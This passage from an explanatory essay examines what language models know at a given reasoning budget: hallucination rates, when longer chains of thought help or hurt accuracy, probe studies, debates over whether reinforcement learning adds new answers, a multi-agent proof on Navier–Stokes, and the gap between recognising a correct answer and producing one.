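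Current models still guess often after heavy thinking. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this on a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains, the rate is

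incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted),

so it leaves out the questions that the model gets right. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it gives a wrong answer to about 24 of the other 40. Some of these may be false memories and not guesses, which the score can't distinguish.

The rate varies widely between models that think at length. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. These differences suggest that training strongly influences whether a model guesses, but the figures don't show how the rate changes when the same model thinks for longer.

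Good recall and frequent guessing can occur together. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the same test, after Claude Fable 5.2. A single confident answer from such a model therefore doesn't show whether the fact belongs in K(b). Rewording the question and reversing its direction exposes many lucky guesses, but it requires many more answers. Calderon and colleagues estimate that fully profiling one frontier model on their 2,150 facts costs about $500.

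## Thinking as a way to reach new conclusions

A model can work out many answers that it never stored, although more thinking can't supply a missing fact. For example, there are about 8 quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, far more than any training text could list, but a method that children learn at school gives the product of any pair. A model that reliably gets these products right must be working them out.

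In long multiplication, the model writes each partial product in turn, then reads them back to add them up. The written text serves as its working memory and, as in the cup problem, adds serial depth.

### More tokens and more samples

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tests the limits of this method in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights. The researchers chose 40 pairs of numbers to multiply at each digit length and sampled six chains of thought per pair. R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly, whether its chain was long or short, but it almost always failed above 12 digits.

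For accuracy to collapse like this, each step must become less reliable as the problem grows, perhaps because the model has to pick out the right digits from many more similar ones. Multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36 single-digit products, and multiplying two 13-digit numbers takes 169. If R1 solved 99% of the six-digit problems and each product had the same independent chance of error, it should still solve about 95% of the 13-digit ones.

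R1 writes more than it needs to on easier problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it wrote 1,388 tokens on average when the researchers set no tight limit. They then stopped its thinking at budgets between 64 and 1,024 tokens and made it answer. R1 lost little accuracy with nearly half as many tokens. Long chains can help much more on harder problems, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's competition problems.

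An experimenter can also divide the budget among separate attempts. In majority voting, the model answers the same question k times and the most common answer is chosen. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and its attempts are independent, a vote of 11 is right 75% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. But if it is right only 40% of the time, a vote of 11 lowers its accuracy to 25%, because voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen. On an open-ended problem, if a model succeeds on one try in ten but makes the same mistake on half of its tries, a large vote will almost always choose that mistake.

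R1 does something like this within a single chain, because it often solves the problem again. These attempts aren't independent, since each can draw on the earlier ones. On a seating problem whose answer is 720, R1 got 480 in the twentieth round of one chain, wrote that this differed from the previous results, and carried on. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls repeated checking of the same idea "rumination", and finds some evidence that chains with more of it are less accurate.

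### Was the answer there at the start?

A model might reach its conclusion before it starts its chain of thought and then only write it out. Researchers can test for this by training a probe to predict the final answer from the activations at each point in the chain. They can also cut the chain short and make the model answer, as in the GSM8K experiment. The model can still work things out while answering, so this method measures what it can reach from that point, not only what it has already computed. The GSM8K results suggest that R1 could often have answered long before it stopped thinking, but not that it had the answer at the start.

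Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on 12 datasets ranging from common-sense questions to competition mathematics. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on these tasks with the aim of making its reasoning short and decisive. In the Parity task, a model must decide whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and it counts through the sequence in its chain of thought. With one digit left to count, the probe assigned the right answer a probability of 51% in both models, no better than chance. Just after the last digit, this probability was 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the smaller model.

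How surprising this is depends on how often the target digit appears. If the digit is rare, the count usually has the right parity already one digit before the end. A probe accuracy of 51% would then mean that the model was keeping a count without computing whether it was odd or even.

In the Cycle task, the model gets a list of one-way links that form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and must determine whether a route connects two points. Here too, the probe could detect the answer only after the chain of thought had traced the route or completed a loop.

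By contrast, on CSQA (common-sense questions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), which depend more on knowledge, the probe did clearly better than chance within the first few tokens. But on almost every task, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave with thinking turned off. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early activations hold a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan.

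The comparison may slightly understate what the model can conclude without reasoning. At the start of a chain, the network is computing how to begin its reasoning, so its activations may lack a conclusion that it could have reached at once if the prompt had required a direct answer. On Parity and Cycle, the better evidence is that direct answers were also close to random, so neither method finds any sign of the conclusion before the reasoning.

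If a model planned its whole route in advance, its early activations should also predict how long the chain will be. Xu and colleagues found that they mostly don't. They did in Parity, but there the length of the chain follows from the length of the sequence, which is in the model's input. In Cycle, where the length depends on the distance between the two points, the predictions were poor.

A model's early impressions can be used to skip some of its reasoning. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens, then turned thinking off if the probe was already confident. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of CSQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the Parity questions, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. The average share skipped across all tasks was just 2.8%, so for most questions the probe was not confident that early.

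Predicting whether a chain of thought will succeed is different from predicting its answer. Before solving a question, a student can often tell that it is a kind they usually get right. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Afzal and others, *Knowing before Saying*, which reports that a model's activations contain information about a chain's success before the chain is complete.

In their own experiments, they also tried to tell correct chains from incorrect ones. They scored each of the smaller model's chains by the five positions where the probe was most certain of an answer. Given one correct and one incorrect chain, this score ranks the correct one higher about 69% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the best standard measure of confidence and 50% for chance. The five positions were mostly near the end of the chain, so this result is little evidence of how early one can predict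 success.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that for many problems, R1's chains of thought have a "sweet spot", a length at which its answers are most accurate. The researchers sampled 50 chains for each of 30 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and sorted each problem's chains into five groups by length. On many of the problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. The same pattern appeared when R1 multiplied numbers with 7 to 11 digits.

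The comparison is between chains for the same problem, so the fall can't come from harder problems getting longer chains. The paper suggests one other explanation, which is that a chain may run long because the model made an early mistake and keeps trying to recover. In that case, the extra length doesn't cause the failure. The paper also describes chains in which R1 finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it while checking, and settles on another. Those are the only chains in which further thinking makes the model lose a correct conclusion it had reached. The paper warns against treating its results as evidence against longer thinking in general, since a hard problem may be unsolvable with a short chain.

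Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, used two set-ups that help to separate the effect of longer thinking from the reasons a model thinks longer. In one, they asked models to think more or less. In the other, they let each model choose how long to think, sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length. On logic puzzles with interlocking clues, OpenAI's o3-mini did better when asked to think more, but when it chose its own length, it did worse with longer chains of thought. The second result alone would have wrongly suggested that extra thinking hurt o3-mini on these puzzles.

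Some of the declines appear whether or not the model chooses how long to think. Gema and colleagues wrote questions such as "You have an apple and an orange. Calculate how many fruits you have", with up to five irrelevant statements about probability between the two sentences. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without thinking, and 85% to 90% of the time with its longest chains in both cases. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80% as the researchers asked for more thinking. In many of the chains, the model considers the simple answer and then returns to the distractions, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

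DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only when it chose how long to think. Asking it to think longer made no clear difference. So the fall in R1 probably arises largely because the chains in which it gets distracted also run longer, while in Opus 4 the extra thinking itself seems to do harm.

The fruit question is in K(b) for Opus 4 when the model answers directly, but it may drop out at a larger budget if the standard of reliability is high enough. The researchers designed these questions to mislead models, and they found no such fall in accuracy on standard sets of arithmetic problems. The nine models they tested date from the first half of 2025.

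The harm also doesn't seem to be inherent in long reasoning. When models predicted students' grades, longer thinking led several of them to rely on plausible but irrelevant details, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Training can help too. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for answering questions about sound. Its accuracy collapsed as its reasoning got longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with reasoning only 35 to 40 tokens long.

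### Does reinforcement learning add conclusions?

Reasoning models learn to write useful chains of thought largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. After this training, they solve far more problems on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether the training lets a model reach conclusions it could not reach before, or only makes it reach the same ones more often.

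The disagreement turns on pass@k. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has two problems:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks much better with one try and much worse with 128, because training has concentrated its attempts on the approach that works for A and removed the rare approach that works for B.

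*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model, which had not had the reinforcement learning, scored lower than its trained version at small k but about 9 points higher at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The base model also solved nearly every AIME problem that the trained model solved.

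They also checked whether the base model would plausibly write the trained model's chains, and found that it gave them a fairly high probability, though they tested only two problems. Base models might do well at large k merely because their output is more varied. Raising the randomness of the trained model's output to the same level helped a little, but the base model still did better.

One reply is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, reinforcement learning helps at every value of k.

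Luck probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the chains behind the base model's rarest successes and found at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems, though these samples are small. The base models also overtook the trained ones at programming, which is stronger evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess.

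Another reply is that the pattern is real but results from the usual way of training, which has nothing to reward when every attempt at a problem fails. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem in some of their experiments. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, eight attempts have less than a 1% chance of including a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before.

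*The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve instead of expanding it. It also reports the view that this is true only in specialised subjects where the base model was already well trained. Teaching by example does not have this limit, as Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on R1's chains of thought beat its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

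The limit can't be inherent to reinforcement learning, because AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It is unclear whether the limit applies to today's largest models, because the language models that Yue and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters and received much less reinforcement learning than a leading company would use.

Much of the dispute is also about which budget to use. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct chain, so saying that the base model could already solve a problem means little without a value of k. A model that is right once in 256 tries doesn't meet the reliability requirement for K(b) unless it can identify the correct one. By that definition, reinforcement learning adds questions to K(b) at a budget of one chain, even if the base model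 could have written every successful chain.

### A proof that took 10,000 agents

The largest reported budget for a single question went into a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof has a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

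According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Each agent was a copy of an unreleased model that could use tools and exchange messages with others. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. A single agent working at the same speed would have needed a century. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

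If someone had asked the model beforehand whether such a flow can blow up, it might well have said yes, but a yes-or-no guess is easy to get right, so this would be weak evidence that it already knew the result. Rather than rely on a guess, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up.

The proof is a better test, and the model did not produce it from its parameters alone. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution relies heavily on a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built blowups by combining infinitely many well-behaved flows. Their method used an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the remaining step was to make it smooth, as the prize problem requires.

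OpenAI's staff also steered the work. About 100 agents had earlier taken about 50 hours to solve a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without friction. The staff put that solution into the prompts of the agents working on Navier–Stokes and later passed the most useful ideas from one group to another. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run. The 88 hours therefore don't give a value of b for any one model, because the model changed and the agents had help from published mathematics and human direction.

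A dispute over credit makes it even harder to tell what the model had stored. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports allegations by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and asked whether the model had trained on them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but it considers this unlikely. If that data contained part of the method, the agents would have been partly recalling an approach instead of deriving it.

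The proof follows from mathematics the model had already learned, but concluding that the model therefore knew the proof all along would assume logical omniscience. OpenAI has shown that a much larger system could derive the proof once. To find out whether the proof belongs in K(b) for the model itself, OpenAI would have to freeze the model, cut it off from the internet, withhold the Euler solution and repeat the run several times, at perhaps several million dollars per attempt.

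## Recognising a correct answer without being able to produce it

An answer can be much easier to check than to find. It took about 10,000 agents to find the Navier–Stokes proof, but a single computer can check the Lean version. Language models are also often better at judging answers than at producing them, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. For example, a model that can't name a factor of 8,633 in a direct answer might still agree at once that 89 × 97 = 8,633. It is debatable whether the model then knows the factors.

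Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap between recognising a good answer and producing one. A factual gap is like failing to recall a name but picking it out of a list. A computational gap arises when checking a solution takes less work than finding one, as with factoring a number or proving a theorem. An aesthetic gap arises when a judge prefers work that it couldn't have produced, as when a language model prefers a stronger model's answers to its own. Nobody can measure aesthetic quality objectively, so K(b), which counts only correct answers, excludes it.

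### Measuring recall and recognition

For a set of facts, Davidson and colleagues measure generation by U_G, the average probability that a model answers an open question correctly. They measure verification by

U_V = (1 − α) × P(accepts a correct answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer),

where α is the probability that a user proposes a wrong answer. With α at 0.5, a model that says yes to everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. To correct for this, they subtract the larger of α and 1 − α, which is the score for always giving the likelier verdict. The choice of wrong answers matters as well, since "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France.

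In one example, Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of a 2013 basketball game, and Alice is right. For games from that period, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produces the correct score 50% of the time, accepts correct scores 80% of the time and rejects wrong ones 88% of the time. If its judgments of the two scores are independent, it accepts only Alice's score in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's in 2.4%. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither.

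### Facts that a model recognises before it can recall them

To find out how the factual gap arises, Davidson and colleagues taught models 150 invented facts, 25 each about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They used two models from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The training text stated each fact in ten different ways but never posed it as a question. In the tests, they asked both whether a proposed answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to offset any tendency to say yes.

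All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a while, a model could judge answers well above chance but produce almost no correct ones itself. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, fell steadily and did not reveal the gap.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost the ability to produce the invented facts, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because a model that has forgotten everything still scores about 50% on recognising the facts but zero on producing them. The scoring doesn't explain why recognition levelled off at a higher score in larger models and after longer initial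 training.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one too, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences did not contradict the old answer, and for some facts accepting both isn't a mistake, since a drug can cure two diseases.

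Commercial models show a weaker version of this with pop charts. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had to judge whether a song held a certain position in a given week. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than the song that held that position a week earlier or later.

These experiments don't measure recognition with zero reasoning tokens. The prompts told the models trained on invented facts to reason before producing or judging an answer. The commercial models ran at low or medium reasoning effort. The table gives averages for stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024.

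| Model | Effort | Produces the answer | Accepts correct answers | Rejects wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 45% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Low | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Medium | 31% | 91% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 64% | 86% | 84% |

More thinking hardly changed which answers the models could produce, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept an answer. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 91% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones.

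The averages are weak evidence that models recognise answers they can't produce, because guessing could explain them. GPT-5.4 at low effort produced 45% of the answers and gave the right verdict 73% of the time. A model that recognised only the facts it could produce, and guessed on the rest, would be right 72.5% of the time (45% + 55%/2). The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives 82.5%, and it scored 83%. The 2013 basketball games do suggest some extra recognition, since 84% of verdicts were correct and the same calculation gives 75%. The best evidence is still the invented facts, which some models judged well above chance even though they could produce almost none of them.

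### Ranking the right answer first

Yes-or-no verdicts depend on how readily a model says yes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by defining knowledge through ranking. Each plausible answer to a question gets a score that should reflect how likely it is to be correct, and every correct answer is paired with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If K is 1, the model counts as knowing the fact perfectly under that scoring method.

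Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. Examples are the probability that the model generates the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, and the probability that it outputs "correct" when asked about the answer. An internal score can use the model's activations, and here it comes from a linear probe.

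Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows three of the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
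| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the candidates perfectly, so by the ranking definition the model knows the answer. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so someone who judged each candidate separately and accepted only those above 50% would reject all six.

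Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom someone married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician and who wrote a book. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, and another language model graded them. If the samples didn't include the dataset's answer, the researchers added it to the candidates.

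The probe ranked the candidates better than any external score for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so if the best external score ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ordered 70% correctly. The best external score was always the model's probability of calling the answer correct, so even without using their internal states, the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

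For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% under the stricter conditions that no sample was correct in any wording and that the model gave the added answer a probability below 1%. Luck can't explain much of this. The paper's counts for the marriage questions average more than 200 different wrong answers per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

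The prompts asked for only the answer, so none of the 1,000 samples included a chain of thought. A chain of thought might have produced some of the missing answers, as it did for the reasoning models that Calderon and colleagues tested. To save computation, the researchers also used only one phrasing per question, although their definition averages over all phrasings. The 9% therefore measures what these models could recognise but not produce without thinking, when each question was phrased in one way.

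### What the probe contributes

A probe learns from examples that people have labelled correct or incorrect, so some of its knowledge might come from that training rather than from the language model. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 questions, excluding any that appeared in the test, so it can't have learned the test answers that way. Training it on half as many questions gave nearly the same results.

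The probe could still have learned general patterns that helped it. Some record labels are the right answer more often than others, and the filters wouldn't stop a probe from learning this. Also, when the model's most probable answer was correct, the training examples paired it with a wrong answer sampled at high randomness. A probe could do well on such pairs partly by favouring clean, ordinary-looking names. This could also help it pick the answers that the researchers added from the dataset, which are clean names too.

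This worry applies to other studies that use probes. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes trained on right answers consistently beat the models' own choices. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that many such results can be explained without hidden knowledge. When the models they tested wrote out conclusions to logical arguments, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

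They then removed most of these cues by asking Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to judge conclusions instead of writing them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model output "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. A probe on its activations gave the valid conclusion the higher score in 96.4% of valid–invalid pairs.

Most of that information was also in the model's output. Villuri and colleagues found that the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked 88.7% of the pairs correctly without a probe. The model always said yes because "yes" outscored "no" even for invalid conclusions, though usually by less. Counting an answer as "yes" only when its lead exceeded a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%, and showing the model four worked examples raised it to 81.4%. Letting it reason for up to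 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, which suggests that thinking did more than correct the bias towards "yes". In an 8-billion-parameter model, the output ranked 98.0% of the pairs correctly, almost as many as the probe's 98.9%.

A bias toward yes can't account for the 40% gap, though. It would add the same amount to every candidate's score, which leaves their order unchanged, and Gekhman and colleagues compared only the order. Their external scores also already included the model's own verdicts. Cues in the wording could still explain part of the gap, although short names offer fewer such cues than written conclusions. Someone could test this by ranking the same candidates with the ten text features, or simple equivalents, and comparing the result with the probe's.

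A model's own probabilities can also provide evidence of recognition, without a probe. Sok and colleagues, who gave models the first token of an answer, tested this on questions where the model hadn't proposed the correct first token itself. They gave it either the correct token or a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. Each token was correct for one question and wrong for another, which cancelled out any effect of the token itself. The four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60–67% of cases, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

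Using that preference to find answers is harder. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B start its answer with each of 36 characters and keep the continuation it scored highest. For two thirds of the questions at least one continuation was correct, but accuracy rose only about as much as it did with an ordinary search over likely answers. The model was usually more confident in its own wrong start than in the correct one.

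### Checking a factor and finding one

The gap between recognising a correct answer and producing it can be far larger for computations than for facts. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, whether the number is 8,633 or one of the 2,048-bit numbers (about 617 digits) used in RSA encryption. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trial division means trying 24 primes. For a 2,048-bit number with two prime factors of similar size, it could mean trying more than 10³⁰⁵.

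A checker turns guesses into answers at a price that is easy to calculate. Suppose that each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and that the checker makes no mistakes. Let E be the expected number of samples until one is correct. The first sample always has to be paid for, and with probability 1 − p the search is back where it started, so

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

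If each guess takes g tokens, each check takes c, and a guess is correct with probability p, finding a correct answer takes (g + c)/p tokens on average. Guessing at random among the 24 primes up to 89 takes 24 guesses on average to find the factor of 8,633. For the 2,048-bit number, guessing at random among primes of the right size takes on the order of 10³⁰⁵ guesses.

Mathematicians have much better methods than guessing, but they are still far from factoring numbers of this size. The largest RSA challenge number factored so far is RSA-260, which Eric Lu factored on September 3, 2026, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). The previous record had stood since February 2020. Anyone can confirm the result by dividing RSA-260 by the 130-digit factor, as Scientific American points out. RSA-260 has 862 bits, and Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that it is as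 secure as a 74-bit key, meaning that factoring it takes about 2⁷⁴ steps. Since 2,048-bit numbers are usually rated at 112 bits, factoring one would take roughly 2³⁸, or 275 billion, times as many steps.

These estimates assume the best published methods, and a better one may exist. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods now used online. The companies write that these flaws "have always existed". According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the findings did not break 2,048-bit RSA.

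One multiplication is also easy only for a computer. Multiplying two 308-digit factors by hand takes about 95,000 single-digit products, and DeepSeek-R1 almost always failed at multiplication above 12 digits. A language model without a calculator might be unable even to check the factors, so "Is this product equal to that number?" could lie outside K(b) at any practical budget.

The formula also shows that an answer's absence from 1,000 samples reveals little about how many samples it would take to produce it. An answer with a probability of 0.3% takes 333 samples to appear on average, but about 5% of the time it won't appear in 1,000. Another absent answer might take a billion. The model's probabilities distinguish the two cases without sampling, because they give p directly for any particular wording.

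### A judge that cannot generate

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a model can contain a perfect judge and still be hopeless at producing answers. They start from a common way to score answers, which compares a model before and after further training. If the original model gives answer y to question x the probability π₀(y | x), and the trained one gives it π(y | x), the score is

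r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where β is a positive constant. An answer scores well if training has made it more probable, however improbable it still is.

Suppose training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 100, then scales all probabilities down slightly so they add up to 1. Every correct answer now scores higher than every wrong one by β ln 100. But if the original model had a one in a trillion chance of answering correctly, the new one has a chance of about one in ten billion, and would need about ten billion samples to produce a correct answer. In general, a score can separate correct answers from wrong ones by a margin δ while the chance of a correct answer grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β).

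Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its probability p of answering correctly shrinks no faster than the inverse of some polynomial in the question's length. Such a model needs only polynomially many samples on average to produce a correct answer, since the expected number is 1/p. They prove that a model that isn't an efficient generator can be trained to judge answers perfectly without becoming an efficient generator.

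This result shows that such a model is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one. An experiment suggests that it can. Researchers trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, to distinguish Hamiltonian cycles from other orderings of the points in a network. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point once and returns to its start. Checking one only requires looking up each link, but finding one is hard in general unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. On new networks, the model ranked the true cycle higher in 99.3% of pairs, but it never generated a correct one. This failure is less surprising because the training had rewarded good judgement, but it shows that a model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them, even when it uses the same parameters for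 both.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The cost of 1/p assumes a judge that never accepts a wrong answer. Multiplication comes close to this for factors, but a model judging facts from memory does not. Let t be the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If someone samples answers until the judge accepts one, the accepted answer is correct with probability

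pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of correct answers (t = 0.80) and 12% of wrong ones (f = 0.12), which was enough to settle most disputes between Alice and Bob. If only 1% of sampled answers are correct and the judge accepts answers at these same rates, the first answer it accepts is correct only 6% of the time. The judge would have to reject over 99% of wrong answers for that first accepted answer to be more likely right than wrong. Allowing more samples doesn't help, because the search stops after about eight tries on average, usually at a wrong answer.

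Choosing the highest-ranked of many samples needs no cut-off, but it improved accuracy only slightly in *Inside-Out*. The three models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average when they chose the most probable token at each step. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the probe chose among 1,000 samples. Those samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe often failed to pick one out. Adding the correct answer to the candidates where it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%, so the models could recognise a fair number of answers that they hadn't produced in 1,000 samples.

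### Whether recognition counts as knowledge

Someone who can't recall an author's name but reliably picks it out of 200 plausible names must have stored something about the author. The same seems true of a language model. The models in *The Future of Facts* had no way to judge the invented facts before being trained on them, so their later success shows that training stored the information in their parameters. On this view, a model that recognises an answer knows it, even if it can't retrieve the answer unaided, for example because it can't find the first token.

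The argument works less well for computation. If someone supplies the factors of a 2,048-bit number, a model or a person with a calculator can confirm them without having known them beforehand. The person who supplied them did all the searching. Counting the ability to check an answer as prior knowledge of it would credit a model with knowing every theorem whose proof it could check, including those nobody has found yet, which brings back much of logical omniscience.

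It matters who supplies the candidate answers. Showing a model a possible fact tests whether it has stored that fact, while giving it the factors of a number saves it from having to find them. Even with facts, whoever writes the list of candidates can supply most of the information needed to identify the answer. Choosing between two answers takes one bit of information, and random guessing is right half the time. Choosing from 200 takes almost eight bits, provided that the wrong answers are plausible and the wording doesn't reveal the right one.

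The judge must also reject wrong answers. A model that accepts both an old and a new answer has stored both associations, but it can't tell a user which one is current. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 91% of correct answers, but this is weak evidence by itself that it can recognise them, because it also accepted most of the wrong ones. Ranking answers is a fairer test of what the model has stored, while acceptance and rejection rates better indicate what a user can learn by asking.

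K(b) is compatible with both views because producing an answer and confirming one count as separate questions. A model can use recognition to answer the open question only if it can generate the right answer often enough and its judge can distinguish that answer from the model's own mistakes.

The same distinction affects attempts to elicit latent knowledge. If a person asks the AI guarding the diamond whether a thief has replaced it with a fake, the question already contains a possible answer, so a reporter that can only recognise the truth might be good enough. But if the thief has used a trick that nobody has thought of, no one will ask about it, and the reporter would have to produce a description of the trick.

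## Models that loop inside the forward pass

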